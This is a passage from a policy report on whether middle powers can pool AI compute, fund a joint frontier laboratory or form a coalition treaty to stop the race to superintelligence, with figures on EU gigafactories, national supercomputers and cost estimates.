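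| Programme | Installed or bought, H100-equivalents | Planned total | Public money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: JUPITER | 24,000 | Same | About €500 million | Running |
| EU: large machines in Finland, Italy and Spain | About 13,000 | Upgrades under way | Shared by the EU and host countries | Running |
| EU: gigafactories | None | 220,000, then 600,000 | Up to €10 billion | Open for bids |
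| UK: AI Research Resource | 5,400 in Isambard-AI | About 110,000 by 2030 | £1 billion for the expansion | Running, growing |
| Canada: Sovereign AI Compute Strategy | Little so far | No chip target | C$2 billion over five years | In preparation |
| Japan: ABCI 3.0 | 6,100 | Same | Separate ¥72.5 billion for private clouds | Running |
| South Korea: government purchases | About 28,000 | About 125,000 | ₩1.46 trillion for the first batch | Being installed |
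| India: IndiaAI Mission | Up to 38,000 | Growing | ₹103.7 billion, partly for other uses | Running |

Two of the planned totals are estimates. Britain wants to expand its research computing twentyfold, which comes to about 110,000 chips if measured from Isambard-AI in Bristol. South Korea's government is due to receive about 50,000 of the more than 260,000 chips that Nvidia agreed in 2025 to supply to the country. Most of the rest will go to Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver.

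The EU is also spreading smaller sums over many sites. It has 19 "AI factories" and 13 smaller branches. The factories give companies and researchers free help and time on EuroHPC machines. The first seven factories cost €1.5 billion, half of it from the EU, according to European Interest's *European institution selects seven consortia to establish AI factories in the EU*. Having a factory nearby helps a start-up in Slovenia, but seven modest machines can't do the work of one large one.

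Few of these machines use much power by American standards. JUPITER draws about 16 megawatts and Isambard-AI about 5. If gigafactories used power as efficiently as the Abilene site, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need roughly 80 megawatts for the computers, and all seven gigafactories would need about 485.

### The gigafactories

The pool depends heavily on the gigafactories, which make up almost two thirds of the compute governments have planned. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) calls for four medium and three large projects. A medium project must start with at least 25,000 H100-equivalents and grow to 75,000, while a large one must start with 40,000 and grow to 100,000. Bidders may build more, but they get no extra EU money for it.

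A project can span several countries. Telia, Nokia and three partners are preparing a bid that would link Oulu in Finland, the Tallinn region, Valmiera in Latvia and a site in Sweden, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*. But EuroHPC's tender requires every such project to have at least 75,000 H100-equivalents at one site by its second phase, so linking small centres is evidently not enough.

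The public would control only part of this capacity. Companies will build and own the gigafactories, and governments will buy computing time from them. The EU pays at most 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment, and national governments must at least match what it pays. If they pay the same amount, public money covers up to 34 percent of that cost. Because the price of computing time also has to cover electricity and staff, governments would probably get less than a third of the capacity. For very large training runs, the owner must give governments a single undivided block of chips, but only on a "best-efforts basis".

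Much of the money is uncertain as well. The EU has committed €1 billion for the first phase, but the other €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. Eighteen of the 27 member states have promised a total of about €3 billion, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*, citing Politico. The Netherlands, which makes the machines that print these chips, said it had no room in its budget.

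The call for bids has not gone smoothly. The original deadline was 12 November 2026. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports that in October the Commission moved it to 3 December because nobody had yet bid. A lack of bids three weeks before the deadline is not very alarming, since bidders for large contracts often wait until the end. But EuroHPC then gave the medium projects until February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports a further extension to 30 December for the large projects. The winners are supposed to start operating within 18 months of selection.

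A lack of customers would be a more serious problem. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* relays complaints from unnamed participants that very few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. They estimate that about 30 percent of current demand is for training and 70 percent is for running models. These claims are second-hand and come from companies that want better terms, but TelecomTV also describes Deutsche Telekom as wary of the economics. A multinational partnership could solve the problem by becoming the large training customer that the gigafactories lack.

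It would still depend on American suppliers. The Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to help the winners get chips, so the plan assumes that Washington, which controls exports of those chips, will allow them. The *Blueprint* makes the same assumption in a footnote.

### Sharing beyond the EU

The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, wants the EU to open the gigafactories to other middle powers. In ECFR's *Capability club*, the EU would form a group with countries such as Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Members would get time in the gigafactories in return for a reasonable payment and access to their own machines. They would also jointly research cheaper ways to build AI, and offer the results to poorer countries that now have to choose between American and Chinese systems.

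The swap would be unequal at first. Isambard-AI is about a twentieth the size of a large gigafactory, so Britain could trade all of the machine's time for only 5 percent of a gigafactory's. Most members would have to contribute mainly money. EU rules would also limit the swap, because the tender requires data from a gigafactory's core activities, including technical logs, to stay in the EU and under the law of a member state. Japanese researchers could perhaps comply by sending their jobs to Europe, but a training run that used a gigafactory and a Japanese cluster together would be much harder to arrange.

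Canada and Germany launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2026, along with a joint declaration on AI. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026), the two countries will work on secure compute, research and training, and may cooperate with LawZero, Bengio's non-profit laboratory for safer AI. The announcement names no chips, budget or site. Canada and Finland have since discussed Finnish participation, according to the AI Governance Tracker. Canada has cheap electricity and has yet to spend most of its compute budget, and Germany hosts the JUPITER supercomputer, so a useful first step would be to reserve a fixed share of each country's next machine for the other.

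### The pool against one American site

The existing machines in the table add up to about 115,000 H100-equivalents. If Alice Recoque is as large as JUPITER, the total rises to about 140,000. The largest American site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by Musk's SpaceXAI. Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents.

A coalition could not use the whole pool at once. If governments release a third of the time on their machines, and linking the sites wastes a fifth of that time, the usable pool is about 31,000 H100-equivalents. The planned total in the table below is the sum of all the plans above, assuming that Canada spends its whole C$2 billion at Abilene's price of about $31,000 per H100-equivalent. The last column assumes that each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its maximum.

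| Pool | H100-equivalents | Share of Colossus 2 | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machines, usable part | 31,000 | 2% | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Existing machines, all of them | 115,000 | 8% | 3.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Gigafactories, first phase | 220,000 | 15% | 6.8 × 10²⁶ |
| All public plans to about 2030 | 960,000 | 65% | 3.0 × 10²⁷ |
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 100% | 4.6 × 10²⁷ |

The usable pool could just about reach 10²⁶ operations in three months. Schwab and colleagues use that threshold to identify frontier developers, so in that narrow sense the *Blueprint* is right that middle powers can already produce a frontier model. But Colossus 2 could do the same run in about two days. While the coalition makes its one attempt, an American laboratory with a site of that size can try dozens of approaches, discard the failures and still finish first.

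Even the total for 2030 is smaller than what one American site has today, and it includes gigafactory chips that commercial customers would use. If governments get a third of those chips, the total falls to 560,000 H100-equivalents, or 38 percent of Colossus 2. American developers will have larger sites by then. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects that Microsoft will finish a 2,263-megawatt site in Wisconsin in 2028. At Abilene's efficiency, that site would have about 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

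These comparisons are rough. Epoch estimates power from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects to be within a factor of 1.4 about 80 percent of the time. It has published a lower power figure for Colossus 2, 946 megawatts instead of 1,246, which would reduce the site's computing capacity to about 1.1 million and make the existing public pool 10 percent of it rather than 8. Owners also divide large sites among many tasks, so the biggest training run may use much less than the whole site.

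China's example offers some hope for a smaller pool. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch's latest estimate, fewer than a completed large gigafactory would have. Yet Chinese developers release models that are close to the American ones. They have more chips elsewhere, years of practice and the option of learning from American models' answers, and a new partnership could not count on any of these at the start. Still, their record suggests that a developer can stay close to the frontier with a small fraction of American compute if it has an excellent team.

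Better methods also help developers who are behind. If these methods cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, a developer with 8 percent of the leader's compute could match the leader's present result in about 2.3 years. With only the usable 2 percent, it would need about 3.5 years. That may be soon enough for running a tax office, but not for defending a network against the newest hacking tools.

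A site equal to Colossus 2 would cost about $45 billion at Abilene's price, more than the roughly €30 billion in public and private money that the EU hopes to raise for all seven gigafactories. The site would need replacing or expanding within a year or two to stay near the frontier, which helps explain why one proposal for a joint laboratory has a $500 billion budget.

### A reserve for the next cut-off

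The existing pool would be much more useful for running models than for training them. In a repeat of June 2026, governments could load open-weight models onto public machines and keep them available to hospitals, ministries and network defenders. Each country could run its own copies, so slow connections between sites would hardly matter.

The most important users need few chips. NATO's use of OpenAI's models peaked at 300 billion tokens a month, or about 116,000 a second. If one H100 handles 1,000 tokens a second when it serves many users at once, 116 chips could carry the average load. Ten times as many, to allow for busy hours and harder tasks, would be 1 percent of the existing public pool, though supplying whole populations would take far more.

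Governments would have to prepare this in advance, with tested copies of the best open models, software that can switch to them, and the legal right to interrupt other users. The gigafactory tender excludes formally classified data from its requirements, so armed forces would need separate secure machines for their most sensitive work.

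## Could middle powers build a frontier laboratory together?

Middle powers could probably afford a frontier laboratory, but it would need American chips, and no group of governments has come close to funding one. The proposals differ enormously in scale. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting with ten people and about $150,000 worth of computing time. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates that catching up with the leading American developers would cost about $500 billion over four years.

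### Who would own it, and what would it make?

Tan and colleagues propose a Public AI Company that several countries would run together. Each country would choose a national member, which could be a private developer such as France's Mistral, a public laboratory such as Barcelona's supercomputing centre, or a regional group. The shared company would handle pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns general patterns from huge amounts of data. It would also sell access through one service instead of twenty. The national members would adapt the models to local languages and run them in local data centres, as national airlines own and fly the planes that Airbus builds.

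In a Taipei Times commentary, Tan and Jacob Taylor add that the laboratory should publish its base models, the product of pre-training, for anyone to use. They estimate that Mistral and Cohere could then move up to 70 percent of their pre-training budgets into specialising models and finding customers. The company's first team would spend three months turning existing open models into a product, rather than starting with a frontier model, which Tan and colleagues estimate would cost $2 billion to train. Governments could later promise to buy the service, take shares or lend public computers, and would close the company if it missed its milestones.

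The "CERN for AI" proposals take their name from the European physics laboratory near Geneva. In July 2024, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, suggested pooling AI research in a similar way, according to Reddel and Pataki's *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment* (2024). The International Center for Future Generations, which also wrote the Plateau and Big AI scenarios, has produced the most detailed design. Its first report, *CERN for AI*, put the cost at €30–35 billion over three years. Its second, *Building CERN for AI*, describes an EU public body with Britain, Switzerland and Canada among its founding members.

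This body would try to make general-purpose AI trustworthy, which includes finding out how models reach their answers. A board of national representatives would set its strategy but stay out of daily decisions. Programme directors would have three months to develop and defend a plan, and would then have wide freedom to carry it out. Universities and companies across Europe would do much of the work, while in-house teams would handle anything sensitive. The International Center expects most programmes to fail and thinks one success in ten could justify the rest.

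Leicht wants an organisation that works like a private company but gets most of its money from national treasuries. Leading researchers would run it. Each member state would appoint a "project czar" of roughly ministerial rank, who would have no say in technical work but whose staff would help the government and the laboratory understand each other. The laboratory would absorb teams from Mistral, Cohere and similar companies without keeping their structures or brands, because Leicht thinks the best researchers would not join a continuation of companies that had failed to reach the frontier.

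So far, governments have chosen something much smaller. On 2 December 2026 France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, a public consortium will own a non-profit laboratory with more than €1 billion in resources for its first phase. Private partners, including the American chip designer AMD and the German company Schwarz Digits, have pledged €800 million of this over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that work should start in the second quarter of 2027.

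| Design | Owner | Money | Product | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus for AI | National companies and laboratories together | About $150,000 to start, then public orders, shares and compute | General-purpose models that each country adapts | Open base models |
| CERN for AI | EU and member states | €30–35 billion over three years | Trustworthy general-purpose AI, scientific uses, hardware | Open at first, more restricted as risks grow |
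| The Moonshot | Governments, later partly private investors | About $500 billion over four years | A frontier model for governments and industry | No plan to publish weights |
| EFAI | Consortium of seven states | Over €1 billion in the first phase, partly in kind | Research on new kinds of AI | Open science, licences undecided |

The seven EFAI governments are also considering lending the laboratory 100 million hours of processor time a year. That would keep about 11,400 chips running day and night, whereas Leicht's plan requires 3 million. EFAI is therefore no rival to OpenAI or Anthropic. Its founders mostly want to study models that predict how a physical scene will change, new training methods, and tools for scientific research. Leicht accepts that a small laboratory might discover something the large ones have missed, but considers it unlikely because a developer with far more compute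 and staff would probably find any better method first.

### The trouble with giving models away

Open base models would make the Airbus company popular with start-ups and universities but weaken each government's reason to pay. If Japan could download the finished model for free, it might leave Germany and Canada to fund the training. Tan and colleagues admit that open source is a way of producing software rather than a business model. Members would need a benefit that outsiders did not get, such as earlier access or a say in which languages the model is trained on.

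Releasing models openly also becomes harder to defend as they improve. The International Center for Future Generations warns that nobody can take back published weights and that users can easily remove a model's safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds that developers and governments have no common standard for when to release an advanced model openly, and recommends basing the decision on tests of each model's risks.

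*Building CERN for AI* proposes a three-stage compromise. The laboratory would publish its early models. When models became too dangerous to publish, it would license their weights to approved companies, which would help fund its research in return. For the most dangerous models, it would keep the weights and answer customers' requests on its own computers. An Airbus for AI that reached the frontier would probably have to do something similar, and would then need to find paying customers like any other developer.

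### How far do Airbus and CERN support the idea?

Airbus is a good precedent for several countries jointly making a product that customers will buy. France and Germany founded it in 1970 because no European manufacturer could match Boeing alone, and Spain and Britain joined later. Brookings attributes its success to the fact that it had its own balance sheet, was responsible for delivering the aircraft, and had binding orders from airlines. By contrast, Gaia-X, a European project to build a shared cloud, had little capital, and no single member was responsible for delivering a product. After years of work on standards, it had not produced a competitor to the American cloud companies.

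But Airbus had much more time than an AI laboratory would. It first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003, 33 years after its founding. Tan and colleagues point out that aircraft makers worked on cycles lasting decades, while AI developers release new models every few months. Governments could also press their national airlines to order from Airbus, but they cannot easily tell millions of people which chatbot to use. In mid-2025 Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, had less than 4 percent of the market even in France.

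Airbus also depended on American suppliers from the beginning, and its first airliner flew on General Electric engines. In 1972 the American government refused, on security grounds, to let General Electric share the core of a newer engine with its French partner, Snecma. It relented in 1973, after Presidents Nixon and Pompidou discussed the matter, and the engine later powered many Airbus A320s. This is mildly encouraging for a laboratory that needs Nvidia's chips, because it shows that an American company's commercial interest can help overcome a security objection. But a jet engine threatened American power much less than a foreign frontier model might.

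CERN is better evidence that governments will keep paying for a shared machine that none of them could afford alone. Twelve European states founded it in 1954, and its members still contribute roughly in proportion to their national income. But CERN does not have to sell anything or beat a competitor. Its founding convention also rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. A laboratory that builds hacking tools for cyber defence would have to keep secrets.

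The World Wide Web also shows why openness may not bring much wealth to the countries that develop a technology. Tim Berners-Lee invented the web at CERN in 1989, and CERN gave it away, but American companies built the largest businesses on it. Tan and colleagues doubt that research consortia would do better with AI, because consortia have the wrong incentives for making products and little access to capital.

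### What would $500 billion buy?

Leicht calls his budget an informed guess and says his figures for chips and data centres "might be off by a lot", though he is more confident that they are the right order of magnitude.

| Item | $ billion | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Company purchases | 25 | About half of the coalition's existing AI developers |
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 | 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class, using 5–6 gigawatts |
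| Rented compute | 25 | Commercial rentals and government supercomputers until the new sites open |
| Energy | 13 | 3 for electricity, 10 for grids and power plants |
| Staff | 65 | About 3,160 people, plus the company shares they give up by moving |
| Foreign AI agents | 3 | American coding agents for the first 18 months |
| Political compensation | 80 | Energy subsidies, payments to host regions and to people who lose out |
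| Total | 486–511 | |

The items do add up to about $500 billion. More than half is for chips and data centres, at $92,000 to $100,000 per chip. At the price of OpenAI's Abilene site, a Blackwell chip and its share of the building would cost about $78,000, so Leicht's figure includes a premium of roughly 20 to 30 percent. He expects the coalition to pay more because it would be inexperienced and buying in a crowded market. The 3 million chips would have the computing power of about 7.5 million H100s, around five times the estimated capacity of Colossus 2 and nearly eight times all the public compute planned to about 2030.

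Some of the smaller figures are less convincing. Leicht allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at his rate of $5–8 million a year each, they would cost only $3–4.8 billion over four years. His $40 billion for 3,000 technical staff works out at $3.3 million per person per year, which also looks generous. The electricity budget looks too low, because at 5.5 gigawatts the data centres would use about 48 terawatt-hours a year, which would cost $2.9 billion annually at $60 per megawatt-hour. Correcting these figures would change the total by a few percent.

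Delay would matter more. In an interview with Reed (2026), recorded on 19 June, Leicht said he expected every six months of delay to add about $100 billion to the project's cost. At that rate, it would already cost nearly $600 billion.

Even so, American companies spend far more. Brookings expects capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to exceed $700 billion in 2026. The moonshot's average of $125 billion a year is about 18 percent of that. Leicht considers the comparison misleading because these companies need many of their chips to serve billions of users, while a new laboratory could spend its first years mainly on research. He bases his estimate on the capacity that one leading American laboratory already plans to add.

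Governments could borrow the $125 billion. Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely members at short notice, and the sum is roughly 0.5 percent of their combined annual output. Germany alone created a €500 billion infrastructure fund in 2025, although it will spend the money over twelve years. The member governments would own the laboratory and could later sell part of it to investors. A government that left early would lose its stake, which would discourage leaving.

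The main reason for middle powers to refuse to fund a joint laboratory is that the money might buy nothing useful. Leicht expects the laboratory to produce its first model within months of the first data centres opening. That model would be a few months behind the frontier, and a frontier model would follow perhaps two years after launch. But he also says that Elon Musk's xAI has ended up renting its computers to Anthropic, and that infighting has troubled Meta's laboratory. Both companies had money, chips and experienced staff. If they struggled to keep up, a coalition starting with none of these would need exceptional leadership as well as a large budget.

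The coalition would also need people who had worked at a leading laboratory. Leicht describes hiring them as a mostly legal form of industrial espionage, since researchers take their knowledge of training methods with them. This may soon stop working, because the laboratories increasingly keep their teams apart, so each recruit knows less. The laboratories also rely on AI agents to write and run much of their code. Anthropic already limits the use of its best models for developing rival frontier models, so the coalition's engineers might start with worse tools than their competitors.

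### The coercion shield

The US government could stop the project by blocking Nvidia from selling it chips. Under what Leicht calls a coercion shield, the coalition would respond by withholding EUV machines, raw materials and, if South Korea joined, memory.

Leicht generally thinks chokepoints are of limited use, but he gives two reasons this threat might work. The whole coalition would have agreed to it in advance, so the Netherlands would not face American retaliation alone. The threat would also frighten Nvidia, which needs those machines and memory to stay in business. Nvidia already prefers selling to many customers rather than depending on a few giant buyers, and it has more influence with the Trump administration than Anthropic does. Leicht hopes the company would lobby Washington to let the sales continue.

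The demand is also modest. Washington would only have to allow a sale that an American company wants to make, without sharing its models or slowing its own developers. American officials might agree because they doubted the project would succeed and did not want to risk their own chip supply over it.

The shield has two serious weaknesses. First, Leicht thinks South Korea and Japan are unlikely to join at first, so the coalition would not control memory, the input whose loss would hurt Nvidia fastest. Second, withholding new EUV machines would work slowly, and cutting off repairs would hit the Taiwanese plants that make Nvidia's processors. That would damage the economy of Taiwan, which the coalition has no dispute with, and reduce the supply of the chips the coalition is trying to buy.

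The threat would also become less believable if the laboratory succeeded, because American intelligence agencies would have a stronger reason to stop it. By that point the coalition would at least have some chips that nobody could take back. If Nvidia delivered 750,000 a year, half would be in place after two years. The project is therefore most vulnerable at the start, when American officials are most likely to dismiss it. Relying on their indifference would be unwise, since an administration that shut off Fable 5 over one safeguard might not wait for a foreign laboratory to prove itself.

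The shield also would not protect members from American tariffs or from losing intelligence and military support. Leicht told Reed that AI policy has no clever solution to this, and that the only remedy is more power generally. The shield would also use up most of the coalition's leverage. If the Dutch use the threat of withholding machines to get chips, they can't easily use it to get access to American models as well.

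### Is it enough to stay a few months behind?

A fast-follower is a developer that aims to stay a fixed, short time behind the frontier. It costs much less than a leader because it can copy proven methods and often train on the answers of better models. Leicht nevertheless argues that a government has no good reason to fund one as its answer to losing access to American models, because a second-best model will not protect anyone if the United States withholds its best ones, and a country is better off buying if the United States keeps selling them.

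He adds that following the leader will get harder. Developers can't learn from the answers of a model they can't use, and they may not know what it can do. Meanwhile, the leader's secret coding agents will speed up its research, so the gap will grow.

Open-weight models offer a partial test of this argument. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best ones trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. In Anthropic's tests after the June cut-off, the open Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same software flaws that had alarmed the US government. So fast-followers can stay close when they can study the leading models. Anthropic's forecast of six to twelve months suggests a longer lead for Mythos, which it kept from the public. That fits Leicht's prediction, but Anthropic is an interested party, and its forecast does not show that the gap will keep growing.

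The followers that have stayed closest are Chinese. Middle-power developers are further back, and each does something different:

- Mistral publishes some of its models and sells to businesses. The International Center for Future Generations says it does not compete at the frontier. Brookings reports that it has expanded into hosting other companies' models and relies increasingly on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft for financing and customers. ASML became its largest shareholder in 2025.
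- Cohere, in Toronto, sells models that companies and governments can run on their own computers.
- Apertus is a fully open model that two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion weights and learned from about 15 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per weight and token, training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixteenth of the 10²⁶ threshold for frontier developers.
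- South Korea's government has national consortia compete for public support. Epoch AI counted eight notable Korean models in 2025, against 59 American and 35 Chinese ones, according to figures from the science ministry that Brookings cites. Brookings does not consider them equal to the best American and Chinese systems.

None of them shows that a middle power can stay only three months behind the frontier. Apertus does have one advantage over a more capable foreign service. Its users' requests can go to computers in Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore or Australia, so if one provider stopped, the others could keep answering.

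Leicht's choice between a complete lockdown and open sales also leaves out short interruptions like the one in June, when a slightly weaker model would have been a useful substitute for most customers. But a middle power has to compare its own model with the best one it can download. Suppose a country loses 100 units in an interruption with no fallback, 35 with a free Chinese model and 30 with a domestic one. The domestic model then prevents only 5 more units of loss than the free one.

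A model built by middle powers would be worth much more if Beijing stopped the release of good open models, or if its users were security agencies that would not trust a Chinese model. These possibilities are a reason to fund a modest domestic developer. Leicht supports encouraging fast-followers through ordinary economic policy, but he objects to giving one of them hundreds of billions of dollars and calling it independence.

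### Put the money into using AI instead?

Many analysts think middle powers should not try to match the frontier. Forethought expects American companies to build superintelligence and wants allies to bargain for access to it. The Tony Blair Institute says countries often waste resources by building their own open models from scratch, because the models soon become obsolete and much of AI's value comes from using it. In *The race worth winning*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in February 2026, before the cut-off, Leicht and Dean Ball similarly argued that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

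Guest authors writing for RUSI have proposed a practical form of cooperation between Britain and Canada. The two countries would jointly fund companies that bring AI into military use, buy systems together under common standards, and share the work of testing them. They would also try out military AI in joint exercises and make it easier for specialists to work in either country. This would cost far less than a frontier laboratory and would be useful even if AI progress slowed. However, it would not help much if access to American models were cut off for long, because a hospital that has reorganised its work around one of those models has more to lose when it disappears.

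Brookings tries to address this risk with what it calls modular sovereignty. Middle powers would share the expensive parts, such as large training runs and computing centres, but each country would control how it used the results. They would concentrate on AI for factories, power grids, hospitals, railways and ports, where American companies are less dominant and buyers may care more about who controls a system than about its price. China is a formidable competitor in this field, having installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

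The Brookings proposal would build on Noetra, a Japanese project that develops models for robots and has investment from 44 companies and organisations. Noetra's timetable is slow by AI standards, with a model that handles several kinds of data planned for around fiscal year 2028 and one designed for robots around 2030. It also plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, so the United States could restrict its access to chips, just as it could restrict Leicht's.

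This narrower effort would also be expensive. Brookings estimates that a credible programme for industrial AI would take several hundred billion dollars over several years, close to the cost of the moonshot. Unlike with the moonshot, much of the money could come from purchases that governments already make. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services. If they committed 2 percent of that to AI systems from coalition members, suppliers would have €40 billion a year in orders and could borrow against those contracts to build the systems. Trade rules limit such favouritism but include exceptions for security.

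Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens are already moving in this direction, having agreed at the same Paris summit to work together on developing and using AI. The French presidency claims that their projects could add up to €150 billion a year to the EU economy between 2030 and 2035, according to Mediafax's *Macron adună opt giganți industriali europeni într-o alianță pentru inteligența artificială*, though this is a political estimate of the best case. But these companies have factories, networks and customers, so they can make money from a good model whether or not they trained it.

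Leicht still prefers to bargain for access and build up industries that American AI needs, and he thinks the moonshot probably won't happen. But if governments treat it as a last resort, it gets more expensive while they try everything else. If they spent two years on access agreements before deciding that they needed their own laboratory, the delay would add about $400 billion to the cost by his rule. Governments could keep the option open more cheaply by preparing sites with permits and grid connections, and by finding out which of their citizens at American laboratories would come home. The sites could run other developers' models in the meantime.

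## Could a coalition stop the race to superintelligence?

A joint laboratory would add another competitor to the AI race. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025), by some of the researchers behind the "Vassal's Wager", instead proposes that middle powers pressure everyone, including the United States and China, to stop before anybody builds superintelligence. Such a coalition could make racing more expensive and might sway a superpower that already had doubts, but it would probably fail against one that thought it was about to win. The coalitions that governments have formed are much milder, asking for safety tests and incident reports without imposing penalties.

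### From signature to embargo

The proposal starts from the race model of Amadori and colleagues, in which a middle power acting alone can do little except back a superpower and hope for a good outcome. The aim is to find something that many middle powers could do together without waiting for Washington or Beijing to agree.

The proposal leaves the technical rules, such as which research to forbid and how inspectors should check compliance, to a separate "verification framework" and suggests borrowing one from another draft treaty. The agreement itself is a way of pushing other states into that framework.

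Governments that signed the agreement would not have to do anything until it entered into force, which would happen only when the signatories together had at least 20 percent of both world economic output and world population. Until then, a government could show it was willing to act without provoking a superpower or paying for sanctions too weak to work.

Once the agreement was in force, members would control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and limit imports of AI services from them. The proposal cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as one precedent. Since 2000, the convention has barred members from trading certain chemicals with non-members, which gave chemical companies a reason to want their governments to join. Members of the AI agreement would give up more, because they would be limiting their own access to American models, and Leicht and Forethought want them to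 bargain for that access.

If a non-member kept working towards superintelligence, the penalties would grow with the danger of its research. Members would first tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then move to broad embargoes, and finally cut the country off economically. The agreement would define each breach and its penalty in advance, and all members would act together. The country would then know what to expect, and would have to spread its retaliation across the whole coalition. The Netherlands had no such protection when it negotiated with Washington over ASML.

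The last step is the use of force. Members would recognise extremely dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, so that a state could claim a right to self-defence.

### Why a superpower might join

The paper predicts that pressure to join the coalition will grow with each new member, because each one increases the disadvantages of staying outside. If one superpower joined, it could severely damage the other. The paper argues that joining would at some point become the better choice for both.

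The game used earlier for the AI race shows how the middle powers could stop the race even if their own penalties are only large enough to make one superpower stop. A superpower gets 5 points if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 1 if both race and 0 if only the other races. Suppose the middle powers can deduct 1.5 points from anyone who races. While both superpowers are racing, each gets −0.5 and would do better to stop. If one stops and joins the coalition, the other gets 3.5 by racing alone, which is still more than the 3 it would get by stopping. But if having a superpower in the coalition doubles the penalty to 3, racing alone is worth only 2, and the second superpower stops too.

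This example makes the first step look too easy because it sets the value of falling behind at 0. A government that expects the winner to dominate everyone else might put it at −10, and a penalty of 1.5 would not persuade it to stop first. The paper's own race model predicts such domination. The need for both superpowers to stop together therefore grows with how decisive superintelligence would be.

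*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the United States might race because it believes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, but that these same beliefs make racing extremely dangerous. A rival that shares them has reason to start a war before it loses the race. Racing also makes developers more likely to lose control of the system and puts liberal democracy at risk. If leaders accepted this argument, they would value racing at well below 1 point even before any sanctions, and a coalition would need to do less to stop the race.

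### Who would have to sign?

The population test is much harder for rich middle powers to pass than the economic output test. The International Monetary Fund estimates world output in 2025 at about $117 trillion, and the United Nations estimates world population that year at about 8.23 billion.

| Members | GDP, $ trillion | Share of world GDP | Population, millions | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
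| European Union | 21 | 18% | 450 | 5% |
| UK, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia | 14 | 12% | 312 | 4% |
| All six together | 35 | 30% | 762 | 9% |
| All six and India | 39 | 33% | 2,226 | 27% |
| EU and India only | 25 | 21% | 1,914 | 23% |
| All six, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 40 | 34% | 1,753 | 21% |

The first six members are nearly 900 million people short, a gap India could close alone. Without India, the coalition would need several very large countries that play little part in making AI chips and have many other uses for their diplomatic influence. India could therefore demand major concessions for signing, and Washington's negotiators could threaten it with serious consequences for signing if they wanted to keep it out.

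The EU and India could bring the agreement into force by themselves. They would control EUV machines but not memory, and restricting memory would take effect much sooner. The threshold measures a coalition's size, and a large coalition may still be unable to slow a data centre. A third condition, such as requiring at least two members that hold a chokepoint, would work better.

The export controls would also affect the two superpowers unequally. China already cannot buy EUV machines, so a ban on chip equipment would hurt it less than a general trade embargo. The United States could reasonably complain that the early penalties fell mostly on it.

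### MIRI's draft, led by Washington and Beijing

The verification framework suggested for the middle-power coalition comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. MIRI's *Summary* describes catastrophe as the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the group's November 2025 draft (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would put the United States and China in charge as the first members of an executive council. Together, the two countries would also pass the middle powers' threshold, with about 43 percent of world output and 21 percent of world population.

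The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The limit is far lower than the thresholds in existing law, at a hundredth of the 10²⁶ threshold for frontier developers. It would have blocked the training of even Apertus, the Swiss public model. People could keep using existing models.

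To enforce the limits, governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones as they leave the factory and monitor their use. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would at first need constant physical access. Scher and colleagues argue that voluntary registration would not be enough, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

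The most controversial part is a ban on some AI research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations would in three years achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations today. A single breakthrough could reduce the compute needed by as much at once, with less warning. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so intelligence agencies, interviews and whistleblowers could reveal whether anyone was breaking the ban.

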